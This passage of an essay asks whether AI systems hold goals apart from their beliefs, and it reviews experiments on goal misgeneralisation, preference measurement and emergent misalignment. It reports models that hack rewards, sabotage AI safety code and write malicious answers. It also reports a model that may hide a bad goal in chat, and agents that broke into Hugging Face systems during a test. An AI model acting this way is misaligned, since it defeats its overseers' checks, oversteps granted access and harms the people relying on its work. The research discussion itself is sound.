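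How much this matters depends on what somebody wants to conclude. Someone who calls a model "goal-directed" may mean only that it reliably earns high reward in training, without predicting what it will do elsewhere. Someone who suspects it of scheming is claiming much more, namely that it behaves well now because it has calculated that this will help it gain power later. That claim requires the model to have a goal that lasts beyond the present task and plans that depend on that goal. Carlsmith thinks discussions of AI risk usually attribute goals in this demanding sense. He doesn't say they are right to, and he considers confusion about goal-directedness one of the most likely ways the whole discussion could be misguided.

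He gives an example of how goals can affect abilities. Bob and Fred, who are equally fit and intelligent, apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to give his wages to animal charities, while Fred doesn't care about animals and enjoys the work. Both will try to do the job well, but Bob will probably be worse at it, because he will handle the animals more gently and their distress will distract him. Replacing Bob's compassion with Fred's indifference would change what he wants, what he notices and how well he works.

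Bob's case shows that the picture of a slot and an engine assumes more than the Humean theory does. Sinhababu expects desires to affect attention and feeling, so he would expect Bob's compassion to get in the way of his work. His theory requires the compassion to be distinct from Bob's beliefs, but it allows the rest of Bob's mind to change if the compassion is removed. Similarly, if changing a trained system's goal also changed its habits and what it paid attention to, that would count against a separate goal slot, but the Humean theory could still be true of the system. It matters more to the Humean theory whether two such systems could agree about all the facts and still pursue different goals.

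## Experiments on whether trained systems have separable goals

If a trained system has beliefs and goals that can vary independently, changing one should leave the other as it was. If engineers make a cleaning robot believe the kitchen is upstairs, it should look for crumbs in a different place but still try to clean. If they then change its goal from collecting rubbish to collecting toys, it should still believe the kitchen is upstairs. An experiment could test this directly by making both changes and measuring the robot's beliefs and its goal separately after each one.

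Some changes wouldn't be evidence against a split between beliefs and goals. A robot that wants to charge only so that it can clean may stop going to its charger when it learns the charger is broken. A new goal may also lead the robot to notice toys it used to ignore, as Amir and colleagues would expect. So researchers would have to look at what the robot pursues for its own sake, and at beliefs that matter to it under both goals. Passing the test would show that this goal is separate from these beliefs, but it wouldn't rule out that some belief could give the robot a new goal.

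The researchers who have come closest to running this test mostly wanted to make AI systems safer or explain why they fail, not to settle a dispute about motivation. Their experiments usually cover only part of the test.

### Same skills, different targets

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran straight past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. Agents that had sometimes met the coin in other places during training were much more likely to go for it. Similar training can therefore produce similarly skilled agents with different targets, which fits Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. But the researchers compared different agents rather than changing one agent's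 goal and checking what it still knew.

In 2023, Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues came closer to finding a separable goal in a maze-solving network. The network moved a mouse towards some cheese, and the researchers found a few places in its internal activity that tracked where the cheese was. Changing a single number there often drew the mouse towards a different spot. They also measured how the network's activity differed with and without cheese in the maze. When they subtracted that difference, the mouse largely ignored the cheese but could still find its way around.

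Subtracting the cheese signal may have removed a goal and left the network's knowledge intact, but it may instead have stopped the network from registering the cheese, since the network then behaved much as it did in a maze without cheese. Similarly, the changed number may have made the network register cheese where there was none. Both edits could have worked without changing the network's attraction to cheese. To show that they had changed a goal, the researchers would need evidence that the network still registered the cheese it no longer approached.

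*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied a design like CoinRun's to language models. The researchers showed a model a series of choices in which a user always chose, for example, a formal AI assistant that avoided harm over an informal one that was fair. The model then had to predict whether the user would choose an informal assistant that avoided harm or a formal one that was fair. Over about 105,000 trials, nine models' predictions followed the moral value only 30 per cent of the time and the style otherwise. Telling the models to follow the value raised the 30 per cent figure to 33 per cent, and asking them to reason first lowered it to 25 per cent.

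These models formed beliefs about what someone else wanted from examples in a prompt, so the benchmark provides little evidence about whether a model's own goals are separate from its beliefs. It does show that two goals can fit the same choices equally well, and that models tend to infer the more superficial one.

### Do a model's preferences survive a change of setting?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure language models' preferences. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent. They then assigned each outcome a utility to predict the choices, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. The largest models' preferences were transitive in over 99 per cent of sampled sets of three outcomes.

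The researchers also tested how these utilities combine with beliefs. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning, weighted by each candidate's chance of winning. In 20 short scenarios, larger models also tended to value an earlier stage, such as working hard, more when it was more likely to lead to a good later stage, such as a promotion. When the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, under which hard work made promotion less likely, the models' values fit this pattern much less well.

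An agent that valued promotion and believed that hard work leads to it would rank the outcomes this way, but so would a model that had only learnt from human writing that people approve of both hard work and promotion. Researchers could test this more closely by convincing a model that hard work harms its chances of promotion, then checking whether it ranks hard work lower and promotion the same as before.

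Mazeika and colleagues also trained a model to choose as a simulated assembly of citizens would, and its new political preferences carried over to questions it wasn't trained on. This is a change of goal, at least if a goal is just a pattern of choices. The test also requires knowing whether the model's factual beliefs stayed the same, because a model that comes to favour a carbon tax might also have come to believe that carbon taxes work better.

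In two of the models, the utilities stayed much the same when the researchers asked in seven languages, relabelled the options or put the questions inside long software engineering records. But *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) reports that reordering the options in multiple-choice tasks substantially changed what all six models it tested chose, though paraphrasing the instructions for everyday tasks mostly changed nothing. Mazeika and colleagues accounted for order by asking each question in both orders and combining the answers.

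*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the task a model was doing when it had to choose between outcomes. Five models compared 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, or with no task at all. The overall order was very stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But on average 60.8 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other differed by a factor of about 2.5 between settings. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one human death for six of the seven world regions where the death might occur. With no task, it did so for none of them.

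Being asked for a school essay gives a model no new information about how bad a death is. An anti-Humean might therefore say that the setting changed the model's preferences by changing how it understood the choice. But the setting also gives the model something to aim at, since some answers make better school essays than others. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it thinks the user expects. If only that belief changed, a Humean can say that the model's desire to give users what they want stayed the same. Either way, utilities measured in one setting shouldn't be treated as the model's fixed objective.

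These rankings may also fail to motivate models to act. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, and these predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know whether a piece was for a high-ranked or low-ranked outcome preferred the work for the high-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

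The models were capable of better work. When Zhou and Ackerman urged them to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time. The prize also had some effect, since work that would fund something plainly harmful won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work that had no such consequence.

At least in writing tasks, these rankings seem to lack the disposition to act that Smith thinks every desire involves. They look like the judgments of a listless person who can say which outcome is better but won't make an effort to bring it about. But a model that didn't believe in the sponsor would behave the same way, whatever it wanted. The experiment is good evidence that a ranking of outcomes isn't automatically a motive, but it doesn't show whether any motives the models have are separate from their beliefs.

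### Reading beliefs from inside a model

The same behavior can fit many combinations of beliefs and goals, so some researchers have tried to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b a text map of a small maze and told it to reach a goal square, one move at a time. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity before the model began to reason.

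On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were the best available according to the reconstructed map. Some moves were mistakes in the real maze, but 57.9 per cent of these were also the best available on the reconstructed map. This is roughly what we would expect of an agent that keeps the same goal and is sometimes wrong about where things are. But Arghal and colleagues specified the goal in the prompt and used it to decide which moves were best, so they didn't discover it inside the model. The real map also usually accounted for more of the moves than the reconstructed one, which suggests that the probe missed some of what the model was using.

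In some mazes the researchers left a key but removed the door it opened. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves took it towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learnt to associate keys with progress in games. We could describe its behaviour as a desire for keys or as a lingering belief that keys are useful. It may be neither, and may instead resemble the behaviour of Robinson and Berridge's rats, which nibbled a lever that had never produced any salt.

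In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated a model's values as well as its beliefs as it moved through a maze. They used a probe to decode its beliefs and inverse reinforcement learning to infer from its moves how much it valued each position. They then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move given those beliefs. This "belief–action gap" averaged 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Meanwhile, the probe's accuracy at locating the model in the maze fell from 34.8 to 13.1 per cent. After reasoning, the model's moves seemed to fit its beliefs and values better, even though its beliefs had become less precise.

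Okcu and colleagues fitted one set of values to the moves the model made before reasoning and another to the moves it made after. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show that the model's beliefs changed while its goal stayed fixed, or that it pursued one unchanging goal more consistently. The first set of values also predicted the model's moves poorly. It predicted 29.2 per cent of new moves correctly, when guessing among four directions would get about 25 per cent right. The second set predicted 45.2 per cent correctly.

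They also tried to change the model's decisions. When they gave it one maze position along with the beginning of its reasoning from another, it usually favoured the move that went with that reasoning. Editing its internal activity was much less effective. Pushing the activity in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as pushing it in a random direction. The reasoning taken from the other position could include claims about where the model was as well as where to go next, so it could have changed beliefs and plans together, whereas the independence test requires an intervention that changes only one of them.

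These researchers say they are not using "belief" as philosophers do. Okcu and colleagues call their terms "operational descriptions" of what they measured. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), which also decodes beliefs from language models, counts something as an internal belief if a simple probe can recover it, without assuming that the model uses it to decide what to do. Mario Giulianelli, who led the first maze study, has asked in an online discussion whether beliefs and values are good basic concepts. The maze studies divide beliefs from values at the outset, which is reasonable when the aim is to find out why an agent fails, but it makes the division part of their method rather than a result.

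### When the same behavior teaches different things

Several studies from 2025 seem more favourable to anti-Humeans, because they suggest that what a model learns from doing something depends on how its situation is described. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, saying for instance that AIs should enslave humans. In a second set of examples, the users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was the same, but models trained on these examples didn't become malicious.

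*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) turns this into a technique. During training, the researchers add an instruction that asks for the trait they don't want, then remove it afterwards. In a simple case, the training answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Models trained with the added line "You always speak in Spanish" learnt to write in capitals but kept answering in English. With the insecure code, the researchers told the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant. Once they removed that instruction, the trained model rarely behaved maliciously.

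Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found something similar in more realistic training (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, November 2025). They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. This kind of cheating, called reward hacking, means earning the reward without doing the work, for example by writing a program that exits in a way that makes its tests appear to pass. As the model learnt to cheat, it also began to do worse things that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

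The researchers repeated the training with a line in the prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated on more than 99 per cent of the tasks, but its wider misbehavior fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The reward function was the same and the rewarded behavior was nearly the same, so the main difference was that the model had been told it was allowed to cheat.

An anti-Humean can say that the two models learnt different things because they understood their situation differently. One learnt to see itself as an assistant that breaks the rules, the other as one that does what people ask, and each behaved accordingly. This would resemble Joan seeing the guest as someone who needs company, or Alice's picture of herself leading her to the apple.

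But Davidson's theory also explains these results, because "cheating" and "doing as I was told" are two descriptions of one action. A model that cheats without permission might do so because it wants a high score and doesn't care about the rules, while one that cheats with permission might do so because it wants to follow instructions. If training strengthens whatever desire led to the rewarded action, the first model will care less about rules in general and the second will become more obedient. On this explanation, the line in the prompt gave the model a belief about what was allowed, and that belief determined which desire training strengthened.

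Another explanation requires neither desires nor an understanding of the situation. Training changes a network less when the network already gave the right answer a high probability. An instruction to speak Spanish makes Spanish answers likely, so training on them changes the network little, and the model stops answering in Spanish when the instruction is removed. *Inoculation Prompting* suggests an explanation of this kind. This explanation fits the results for Spanish and capital letters well, where it would be strange to say that the model had come to see its situation in a new way. It may be less complete for MacDiarmid and colleagues' model, because the instruction there didn't prevent the cheating, only its spread to other kinds of behavior.

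These studies show that a reward function doesn't determine what a model later pursues, even when the rewarded behavior is the same. They are weaker evidence about whether either model's goal was fixed after training, because they compare two models with different histories, while the independence test requires changing what one model believes.

One result in *Inoculation Prompting* comes closer. The model that had seemed harmless behaved maliciously when told "You are evil", so it had learnt the trait but didn't normally show it. This prompt tells the model how to behave as well as what it is, so it doesn't change belief alone. But "You write insecure code" also brought back some of the malice, and so did "You write secure code", which is hardly a request for malice. A Humean could say that the model had a standing desire to cause harm that certain prompts switched on. An anti-Humean could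 say that reminders of its training changed how it saw itself. The effect of "You write secure code" is awkward for both, since seeing oneself as a careful programmer is no reason to do harm. It looks more like the model had learnt to associate malice with the subject of code.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that ordinary safety training on chatbot-style conversations made their model behave well in such conversations, but not when it carried out longer tasks on its own. The model may have had different goals in the two settings, or one bad goal that it had learnt to hide when chatting. Only the first possibility would count against a single fixed objective.

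To test whether the model that had cheated without permission has a goal separate from its beliefs, researchers could convince it after training that cheating had been allowed all along, without asking it to behave differently. If it stopped sabotaging other work, its bad behavior would seem to depend on how it understood what it had done. If it continued, training had probably given it a goal that no longer depended on that understanding. Even if it stopped, a Humean could suggest that it had always wanted to act as its developers intended and had been wrong about what they intended. The researchers would then have to look for signs of that desire from before they corrected the mistake.

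### Language agents and the motives people give them

In some systems, the programmers themselves have separated goals from information. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss language agents, which combine a language model with a program that records observations, goals and plans as sentences and gives the relevant ones back to the model. In a simulated town called Smallville, one such agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do at the party and used their suggestions.

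Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that on most leading theories this agent can have beliefs and desires. If to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about were one's beliefs true, the agent seems to desire the party. Davidson's interpretationism supports the same conclusion, because those conversations would be hard to make sense of without attributing that desire to the agent. The agents also consult their goals when deciding which new observations deserve attention, which is one of Sinhababu's marks of desire.

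Theories that tie desire to pleasure challenge this argument. If a desire must include a disposition to feel pleasure, and these agents feel nothing, they have no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we can imagine someone who acts purely from duty and takes no pleasure in it. Sinhababu would reject this reply because he thinks even a dutiful person feels relief or dread.

If language agents do have beliefs and desires, one could delete the sentence that gives an agent its goal of throwing a party and keep every observation. The agent would probably stop sending invitations and still know who lived in the town. That would be a fairly clean example of changing a goal without changing beliefs, but it would work because the programmers stored the two as separate sentences. The language model that turns these sentences into plans has tendencies of its own, which nobody can edit by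 deleting a line. The argument from dispositions also doesn't show that the agent's beliefs and desires are distinct states, because it defines each partly in terms of the other. An agent with besires, single states that are both belief and desire, could have the same dispositions.

People already explain language agents' behaviour by citing motives. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have been motivated mainly by wanting to understand how the test was scored, rather than wanting to steal the answers.

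METR's investigation covered what the agents did, the reasoning they wrote down and how they worked together. We would use much the same evidence to explain a break-in by a group of people, and it can make one motive much more likely than another. Written reasoning is relevant because it can strongly affect what a model does, as Okcu and colleagues' experiments with borrowed reasoning showed. But in their mazes, the model's preferred move had usually settled hundreds of words before it stated a decision. An agent could therefore write down some of its reasons after making the choice they seem to explain.

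Even if METR named the right motive, the agents may have wanted to understand the scoring only to get a high score, or because they thought this was part of the task. These motives would lead to different behavior if the scoring were already public, or if the agents believed that nobody would score them. A record of one incident shows only what the agents did given their beliefs at the time. To find out whether they had a goal separate from their beliefs about the test, researchers would have to change what the same agents believed about it and see what they still tried to do.
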